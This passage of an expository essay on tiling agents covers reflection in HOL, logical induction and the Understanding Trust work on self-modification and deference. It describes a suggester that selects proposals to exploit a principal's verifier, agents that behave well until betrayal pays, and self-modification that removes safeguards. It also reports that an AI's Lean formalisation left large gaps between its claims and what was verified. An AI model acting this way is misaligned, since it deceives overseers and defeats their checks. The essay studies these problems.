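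The designers accept K because of the induction. The agent acts as they want, but it cannot give this reason for relying on K, because it cannot carry out the induction in K. If K proved that all its theorems are true for every value of κ, it would prove its own consistency. K proves only that it is consistent if κ > 0.

### An implementation in higher-order logic

A principal that wants to use reflection in software needs a theorem prover that supports it. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) added a reflection principle to HOL4, one of a family of proof assistants based on higher-order logic (HOL). Ramana Kumar and three colleagues had earlier formalised HOL inside HOL4 and, according to MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had shown that whatever HOL proves is true in all models of HOL.

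That result alone isn't enough to conclude φ from "φ has a proof". One reason is that HOL might have no models, in which case every statement is trivially true in all of them. The second incompleteness theorem implies that HOL cannot prove it has a model. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that there is a large cardinal, a set so big that the usual axioms of set theory do not prove it exists. They use it to build a model of HOL within HOL.

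Second, φ might mean something different inside the model than outside it. For example, a symbol that stands for addition in HOL could in principle stand for something else in the model. For each φ, their program produces a theorem that links the two meanings. The principal can then argue that if φ has a proof, φ is true in the model, and therefore φ holds.

This gives one level of reflection, like the step from PA to PA+1. It covers proofs in HOL but not proofs that use the large cardinal. To get further, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals and implement model polymorphism, a version of the κ construction in which the unspecified object is a model. These assumptions are much stronger than anything PA-based agents need. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar also derived part of the earlier assumption, that HOL contains a model of set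 theory, from a simpler axiom.

Open Philanthropy asked anonymous reviewers to assess the paper while it was considering a grant to MIRI. Soares (2016) quotes and answers them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*. The external reviewer pointed out that the paper contains no case study. It mentions self-updating programs as a motivation, but Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried to verify one, and the approach might fail at scale in ways that are hard to foresee.

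The reviewer also noticed that HOL4 now had a definition of "proof in HOL", but apparently no program inside the logic that could take a proof and check it. A self-updating program would need one. Milawa, by comparison, has a working checker.

Soares agreed with this assessment. Kumar was leading a follow-on project to implement reflection, but it had been slow because HOL itself needed further development. Soares said the aim was to find out which problems appear when writing the theory as code, and to encourage researchers in program verification to build tools for systems that change themselves. He said nobody intended to build practical AI systems out of reflective theorem provers.

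One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers suggested easier ways around the obstacle. Agents could add enough reflection axioms at the start to cover any finite number of generations, or have a modular design and improve one part at a time. Soares answered that MIRI had tried modular designs and found they didn't help. He granted that finite methods help in a sense, but said they don't address the underlying problem, because the researchers were trying to understand self-reference and had no arithmetical agents they wanted to run.

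The reviewer's suggestion is a good one for anyone who wants to run such agents. An agent that rewrote itself a million times a second for a thousand years would go through about 3 × 10¹⁶ generations. If its designers started it in PA+10¹⁰⁰, even the last of those generations would be far above plain PA. The endless constructions are therefore mainly of theoretical interest. They show what an agent would have to give up to rely on later versions of itself without counting them.

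### The toy problem and the "cheating" solution

The 2017 post *A cheating approach to the tiling agents problem* tried to turn the requirements into a concrete test. The test runs for a fixed number of rounds. In each round, an agent receives the code of a program P and a limit of N computation steps. It has to say what P returns and supply the code of the agent that will play the next round.

N steps are too few to run P but more than enough to find a PA proof of what P returns. The questions get harder, so the first agent cannot answer them all in advance. After each answer, the test program runs P to find the right answer and checks whether a PA proof of it can be found in far fewer than N steps. The agent gets a point if its answer is right or if there is no such proof.

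The post's agent, A, reasons in PA + Con(PA). It begins each round by ignoring the question. It spends a small, fixed amount of computation looking for a program B such that, if every copy of A hands all its work to B, the test provably ends with a high score. It then hands its work to the best B that it finds. One such B works as follows:

- Search for a PA proof that P returns some value, using slightly fewer than N steps.
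- Answer with the value in the first proof found.
- Name A as the next agent.

A can prove that this B gets every point. Every copy of A ignores its question while choosing, so every copy runs the same computation and chooses the same B. PA can prove this. A then has to show that B's answers are right, and Con(PA) guarantees that they are, because a finite calculation determines what P returns.

A knows exactly what its successor will do with PA + Con(PA), which is to repeat the search for B and get the same result. A therefore never has to show that whatever its successor proves in that theory is true. The only proofs A cannot foresee are the ones B finds in PA, and Con(PA) is enough for those. In effect, the design restarts the compromise with one stronger theory and one weaker theory in every round.

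The solution arguably meets all the requirements. A can't answer the questions in advance, it names itself as its successor, and it uses the same logic to answer questions and to choose the next agent. The post still calls this cheating, because A has found a roundabout way to copy itself. A B that named itself as the next agent would score just as well, so A appears in the next round only if its designers break ties in its favour. The post suggests some further principle should exclude this trick but doesn't find a satisfactory one.

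The weakness is that A cannot approve a successor that uses PA + Con(PA) to discover a better B than A could have found, because A would have to predict that discovery. A can still approve small changes to itself, such as removing an inefficiency that provably doesn't affect the choice of B. A commenter saw the same limit in the general method, in which agents simulate each other's use of the stronger theory and rely on PA for everything else. The commenter also worried that the simulations might multiply, with each agent simulating every other one. The discussion ended with the suggestion that the next toy problem should require real self-improvement, which nobody there knew how to formalise.

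### Comparing the constructions

A designer would like the chain of offspring to be able to continue without end, each offspring to be as strong in mathematics as its parent, each theory to prove only true statements, and each parent to be able to rely on every kind of proof its offspring finds. The table includes the theories T+n for comparison, and its entries are based on the assumption that PA and ZFC are sound.

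| Construction | Can the line continue forever? | Do offspring keep their parent's strength? | Are all theorems true? | Which of its offspring's theorems can a parent accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T+n, starting from PA | No | No, each generation loses a level | Yes | All |
| Herreshoff's sequence | Yes | Nearly, and every generation has PA+k for all k | No, each theory proves that ZF is inconsistent | All |
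| Fallenstein's sound sequence | Yes | Nearly, and the ordinal falls only finitely often | Yes | Π1 sentences |
| Parametric polymorphism | Yes | Yes, the theory stays the same | Yes, for every value of κ | All, if κ > 0 and with κ reduced by one |
| The PA + Con(PA) agent | Yes, for as many rounds as the test has | Yes, the program stays the same | Yes | PA's answers to the test questions |

Parametric polymorphism comes closest, but its agents still cannot use all the work of an exact copy. *Vingean Reflection* describes an agent that faces a hard decision and sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, choose an action. The agent knows that the copy acts only on proofs of safety, so it could save time by taking the same action. But with parametric polymorphism, when the copy has proved that the action keeps the warehouse cold through day d + κ, the agent can conclude only that it stays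 cold through day d + κ − 1, one day less than its rule requires. The agent could rely on the copy if the copy were acting tomorrow instead.

A further problem with the descending sequences is that an agent using one can approve an offspring that reasons in the next theory, but not an unchanged version of itself. If it has a strict safety requirement, it may prefer to shut itself down, because it cannot prove that it will act safely tomorrow. It can avoid this by moving to the next theory, but then it has to rewrite itself whenever it examines its own code. An agent that uses parametric polymorphism can keep its code unchanged. Yudkowsky objected that this works only because the passage of time provides the change, by moving the copy one day into the future.

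A commenter on the post thought that an agent should not imitate its copy at all. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that it will take a certain action. The agent could reason that it takes only safe actions, so this one must be safe, and then take it. The prediction would come true whatever the action was, without anyone having checked that it was safe. In response, the post added the condition that the copy must have decided without imitating anyone, or at least that the chain of imitation must lead back to an agent that did.

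## Deferring to a stronger reasoner without certainty

A controller can't prove that a real warehouse will stay below 5 °C all year, because the compressor or the power could fail. It can only conclude that this is likely and choose the action with the best expected result. Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply to such an agent, because the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, an observation that Demski and colleagues credit to Stuart Armstrong in 2013. But the agent also loses the protection that let it accept proofs from a suggester it didn't trust.

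### A suggester that has seen the coin

Suppose an action pays $50 if a coin has landed heads and $10 if it has landed tails. The principal hasn't seen the coin and thinks heads and tails equally likely, so it expects $30 from the action. It can always get $20 from a safe action instead, so its verifier approves any proposal with an expected value above $20.

The suggester has seen the coin, and it proposes the action only when the coin has landed tails. Each time, the verifier calculates an expected value of $30 and approves, but the principal gets $10. Over a thousand coins, the principal takes the action about half the time and the safe option the other half, earning about $15,000. It would have earned $20,000 by ignoring the suggester.

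The verifier's arithmetic was correct, but the principal overlooked the fact that the suggester chose to make this proposal. Further facts like this one can overturn an expected value but not a valid proof, so if the verifier had demanded a proof that the action pays more than $20, the suggester could not have exploited it.

The principal can take that fact into account if it has an opinion about the suggester. Suppose it assigns probability q to the suggester being helpful and proposing only on heads, and otherwise expects it to propose only on tails. Both kinds of suggester propose half the time, so after a proposal the chance of heads is q, and the expected value is 10 + 40q dollars. This exceeds $20 only if q is above 1/4. The principal therefore cannot judge the proposal without also judging the suggester. This is easy with one coin, but a suggester that knows a million relevant facts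 can select its proposals in ways the principal has never thought of.

### What a reasoner can know about its own probabilities

Self-reference still causes trouble for an agent that reasons with probabilities. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L equivalent to "the agent assigns L a probability below 30%". If the agent always knows exactly what probabilities it assigns, it has no stable probability to assign to L. If it assigns less than 30%, it knows that L is true and should assign 100%. If it assigns 30% or more, it knows that L is false and should assign 0%.

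In a 2013 draft report, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz avoid the contradiction by allowing the reasoner a little uncertainty about its own probabilities. Write P(φ) for the probability it assigns to φ. Their reflection principle states that for all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

The reasoner thus knows each of its probabilities to within any margin, however small, but doesn't have to know the exact value. The principle settles the case of L as follows:

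1. If P(L) were below 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of this, and so certain of L. Then P(L) would be 1.
2. If P(L) were above 0.3, the reasoner would be certain of that too, and so certain that L is false. Then P(L) would be 0.
3. So P(L) is exactly 0.3. The reasoner is certain that it lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and between any closer bounds, but it gives only a 30% chance to its being below 0.3.

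Christiano and his co-authors proved that some consistent assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle for every sentence at once. Their proof doesn't provide a practical way to compute one, and Demski and colleagues call the system computationally infeasible.

The larger problem for delegation is that the principle covers which probabilities the reasoner assigns, but not whether the reasoner is right. A reasoner can assign a probability of 99% to "P never halts", know that it has assigned it, and still be wrong. The principle also doesn't cover another agent's probabilities.

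It doesn't even imply that the reasoner should follow its own probabilities. Sentence L states that the reasoner assigns L a probability below 30%. If someone reliable tells the reasoner that this is true, it should become certain of L rather than keep its probability low.

### Logical induction

Classical Bayesian decision theory also has difficulty with delegation because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a principal would have no use for a subordinate prover. The principal with an hour to spend needs probabilities for mathematical statements it hasn't had time to settle.

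*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor, 2016) describes a way to assign such probabilities by treating them as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Every day the market sets new prices, and a theorem prover running in the background settles more sentences. A trader is a program that uses the prices to decide what to buy and sell, and its running time on day n is at most polynomial in n. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader exploits.

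The abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, gives the digits of π as an example. If late digits are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n. If it stayed at 20%, a trader could keep selling 20-cent shares that each pay $1 if the claim is true, pay out on about one in ten, and make unlimited profits.

The paper also gives an algorithm that produces such prices, although it is far too slow to use in practice. The paper then derives many properties from the single requirement about traders, two of which are directly relevant to delegation.

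**Belief in consistency.** Let T be a consistent theory whose axioms a program can recognise, and let f be any computable function. As before, Con_T(m) means that no T-proof of at most m symbols ends in a contradiction. The probability that the inductor assigns to Con_T(f(n)) on day n approaches 1 as n grows. This holds even if f grows like a tower of exponentials, so the inductor eventually assigns high probability to T having no contradiction up to lengths it could never check.

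The reason is that every share in these sentences eventually pays $1. If their prices fell below 99 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could keep buying them and never lose. T can be stronger than the theory in which the background prover works, so an inductor whose prover works only in PA comes to believe the corresponding sentences about ZF.

This is useful to a principal that receives a certificate that T proves "P does not halt within 10¹⁸ steps". If that statement were false, T would contain a contradiction whose length the principal can bound, and an inductor may assign such a contradiction a very low probability without having a proof that there is none. The report "P never halts" is harder to accept, because a P that halts very late produces only a very long contradiction, and no computable bound covers every case. The inductor also never becomes certain of full consistency.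 An inductor based on PA assigns Con(PA) a probability that converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

**Self-trust.** Let φₙ be a sentence that the inductor considers on day n, from a sequence that a program can generate efficiently, and let f(n) be a later day. Write Pₙ(φ) for the price of φ on day n, and Eₙ for the value that the market on day n expects a quantity to have. For a fixed probability p, the theorem states that

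Eₙ(1(φₙ) · Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)) ≳ p · Eₙ(Ind(P_f(n)(φₙ) > p)).

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is 0 if the later price is at or below p, 1 if it is clearly above p, and rises smoothly in between. The sign ≳ means any shortfall of the left side below the right side tends to zero as n grows.

If the inductor assumes that it will later give φₙ a probability above p, then today it gives φₙ a probability of at least about p. The threshold is gradual because of sentences like L, whose truth depends on which side of a sharp threshold the price falls.

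### Why a trader enforces trust in later prices

Take p to be 90%, and consider a contract on φ that is void unless the later price of φ is above 90 cents. If it isn't void, the holder pays 90 cents for a share in φ. On the later day, the holder has either nothing or a share that sells for more than it cost. If today's market paid traders 5 cents to take the contract, a trader could take the 5 cents and get out later at no loss. The trader could repeat this for unlimited profits, so a logical inductor cannot go on mispricing such contracts.

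The trader closes its position by selling to the same market. If the contract were instead void unless some other agent gave φ more than 90%, the trader's own market might still price φ at 40 cents. The trader would then hold a share that cost 90 cents and sells for 40, and the argument would fail. The theorem therefore covers a later version of the same reasoner, which has the same traders and has seen more theorems, but not a different reasoner, however powerful.

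An inductor can still learn to trust another agent from that agent's record. Suppose the other agent regularly announces sentences, and the theorem prover later confirms nearly all of them. A trader that buys shares in the announced sentences would profit if their prices stayed low, so the prices rise. But the record contains only sentences that somebody eventually settles. The other agent could be right about all of these and wrong about the sentences that nobody settles, which are the ones the principal most needs help with.

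Both theorems also hold only in the limit. An inductor can have absurd prices for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days and still be a valid inductor, and Demski and colleagues note that its early beliefs can be almost anything. A principal that has to decide on a particular day cannot tell from the theorems whether that day is late enough. For the same reason, a good record doesn't protect the principal against an agent that behaves well until a decision is worth betraying the principal for.

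### Preferring to leave a successor alone

An agent can trust a successor's beliefs and still not know whether to let it act. In 2019 Demski and Garrabrant observed that the results on trusting a smarter future self covered only limited decision procedures, such as satisficers, which look for an action that is good enough. The agents that act on any proof of G are of this kind. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, cited in later work as DHR25) extends tiling to agents that maximise expected utility. Demski drafted it in 2024 for the ILIAD conference, according to his *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026).

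In this paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify it when given the chance. Trust therefore depends on which modifications are available. The two agents can be the same agent at different times, which is the case the paper focuses on.

Many agents fail the test. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the flip, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45. But once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that takes the result into account refuses. If it could modify itself before the flip, it would want to become an agent that pays.

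Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) avoids this by having the agent do what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything. One version, UDT 1.1, chooses its responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the world rewards it only for its behaviour and not for how it arrives at that behaviour. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust anyone, having worked out everything in advance, as in the constructions that give up the Vingean principle.

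The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response when it is needed, which is more realistic, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press will be green with probability q, then pressing green has an expected value of 10q dollars and pressing red 5(1 − q) dollars. It therefore presses red if q is below 1/3, and it would like to modify itself into an agent that always presses green.

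To prove that UDT 1.0 tiles, the authors have to exclude such problems. They also assume that a self-modification can fix only one other choice and cannot force further modifications. Suppose a warehouse controller could rewire itself on Monday so that it will run the compressors at 70% on Tuesday. The argument that it gains nothing by this goes as follows, with the paper's names for the assumptions:

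1. Rewiring itself is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire itself and then choosing 70% on Tuesday anyway (Fine-Grained Fairness).
2. That is worth at most as much as the best combination of an ordinary action on Monday and a setting on Tuesday. Say the best combination is worth 100 points.
3. The controller expects at least 100 points from acting well on Monday and leaving Tuesday to "whichever setting belongs to the best combination", although it doesn't know which setting that is (Faith in Joint Argmax).
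4. Its usual rule will pick that same setting on Tuesday (Action Coordination).
5. It knows that it will follow its usual rule on Tuesday (Knowledge of Decision Procedure). So it already expects at least 100 points without rewiring itself.

This meets the Vingean principle, since the controller doesn't predict what it will do on Tuesday. But the paper admits that line 3 comes close to violating the principle, and compares it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The controller has to estimate the value of its future choice as accurately as if it had already made the choice, which a principal with a smarter successor can hardly do. The argument also requires the controller to have expectations about its own expectations, so it needs a framework like probabilistic reflection to avoid paradox.

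The theorem also allows ties. If rewiring is worth exactly 100 points too, the proof does not rule it out. The theorem concerns whether the agent keeps its decision rule, not whether the rule is good, so it applies equally to a controller that is trying to spoil the stock.

### When the agent slightly doubts its future choice

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption in line 3. Suppose the controller expects only 97 points from leaving Tuesday's choice to itself, because it might miscalculate. The other lines are exact and the argument uses line 3 only once, so the 3-point error doesn't grow. Rewiring can look at most 3 points better than the best ordinary action. In general, if the controller underestimates the value of its future choice by at most ε, it expects to gain at most ε by modifying itself.

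This step is simple and convincing, but a small gain can still motivate a large change. An agent that maximises expected utility would modify itself for a gain of 0.001 points, and the modification might remove an entire safeguard. A bound of ε helps only if each modification also carries a utility penalty greater than ε, or if ε falls to zero.

The paper argues that a learning agent's ε falls to zero on average. It uses a model by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer in which bounded agents learn the value of each combination of actions from experience, and it allows for errors in lines 4 and 5, which add to the error in line 3. However, the average can fall to zero even if the agent keeps making serious errors. If it makes one on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it makes a thousand in the first million days, or one every thousand days, and the average keeps falling. The errors still matter because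 they never stop, and one permanent modification is enough to end the line of agents.

The learning argument also needs conditions on how the agent's choices relate to one another. In the paper's example, one action on Monday is worth 0.9 or 0.2, depending on Tuesday's choice, and another is worth 0.8 or 0.1. The first action is better whatever the agent chooses on Tuesday. But if the agent expects to make the worse choice on Tuesday after taking the first action, and the better choice after taking the second, it compares 0.2 with 0.8 and picks the worse action. The paper excludes such cases by assumption, or restricts its claim to situations where the agent can check that they don't arise.

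As a third option, the agent can commit to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, but less and less often. It doesn't have to make any irreversible modification, since by line 1 it can learn the value by pretending. But it would occasionally have to switch off the compressors in July, which is hard to accept in a warehouse and unacceptable where a single bad action is catastrophic.

Another difficulty is that a successor might run its own market, which would create a second set of prices. The paper lists the extension to this case as an open question, so its results apply to an agent that trusts its own later choices, but not yet to one that hands over to a separately built reasoner. Demski's sequel, *Communication & Trust*, relaxes a different assumption. It drops the special class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain, and gives every action some chance of disrupting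 the agent's computation. Demski calls it an incremental improvement.

### One inductor trusting another

Demski and colleagues want to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction, but the two fit together poorly because an updateless agent does what its earliest beliefs recommend, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs are nearly arbitrary. The agent should rely on its later conclusions unless it has a good reason not to.

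They illustrate the idea with a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is biased and the predictor first shows the agent some practice flips. If the predictor uses those flips to work out what the agent would have done, the agent should use them too, and pay if it estimates the chance of heads at less than 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. They have conjectures but no theorem for beliefs that change through computation instead of observation.

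Demski has since given these questions a lower priority. According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, he currently uses one logical inductor to represent human scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent progress in AI, and asks when the first should trust the second. This question is much closer to the situation of a principal with a stronger subordinate.

*What Comes with Cheap Math*, a 2026 post on a project with Anson Berns, describes an attempt to answer this question. The project takes its criterion for trust from *Deference Done Better*, a 2021 philosophy paper by Kevin Dorst and colleagues. They say you defer to an expert if you would rather make any decision using the expert's opinions than your own, and they show that this is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours.

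The criterion concerns opinions, and in the coin example the suggester's opinion about the coin is perfect. If the principal could find out what the suggester believes, it would take the action on heads and the safe option on tails, and earn $35 on average, but it earns $15 when it lets the suggester decide what to propose. To benefit from a stronger reasoner, the principal needs the reasoner to have accurate beliefs, and it needs some assurance that the reasoner will report them honestly or act on them for the principal's benefit. The post acknowledges part of this when it calls its approach an outer-alignment scheme only, meaning that it specifies what the AI should aim for but doesn't ensure that a trained system will have that aim.

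Demski argues that the research could nevertheless give AI alignment a formal target. If researchers could state the conditions under which people can justifiably trust an AI, developers would know what to build. The test in *Understanding Trust* is whether people would have cause to wish things were otherwise if we built AIs according to a given proposal. The same definition can also be applied to an AI's trust in people. A system that trusts people in this sense does not want to interfere when they decide to change it or shut it down.

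The target is attractive because it doesn't depend on how an AI works internally. But a formal condition is useful only if somebody can check that a real system meets it. The existing theorems assume that the agent knows its own decision rule and can accurately estimate the value of its future choices, and nobody knows how to verify either assumption for a large trained model. Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems have a long way to go before they can offer significant practical advice.

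The post also lists several weaknesses in its models, including a naive decision theory and no treatment of self-fulfilling prophecies, where announcing a prediction helps to make it true. Demski has objected to a rival approach, arguing that interesting learning systems converge too slowly for their eventual behaviour to be a guide. The same objection applies to logical induction, whose theorems describe only its behaviour in the limit.

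Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the project's mathematics and checked it in Lean. When the post appeared, its author had not read the Lean proofs or even the theorem statements. Questioning the AI about the formalisation had already exposed several large gaps between the claims and what Lean had verified. The author expects more gaps and warns that an AI can make almost any argument work by adding assumptions. People still have to judge whether the two inductors resemble human researchers and the AI systems they might trust.
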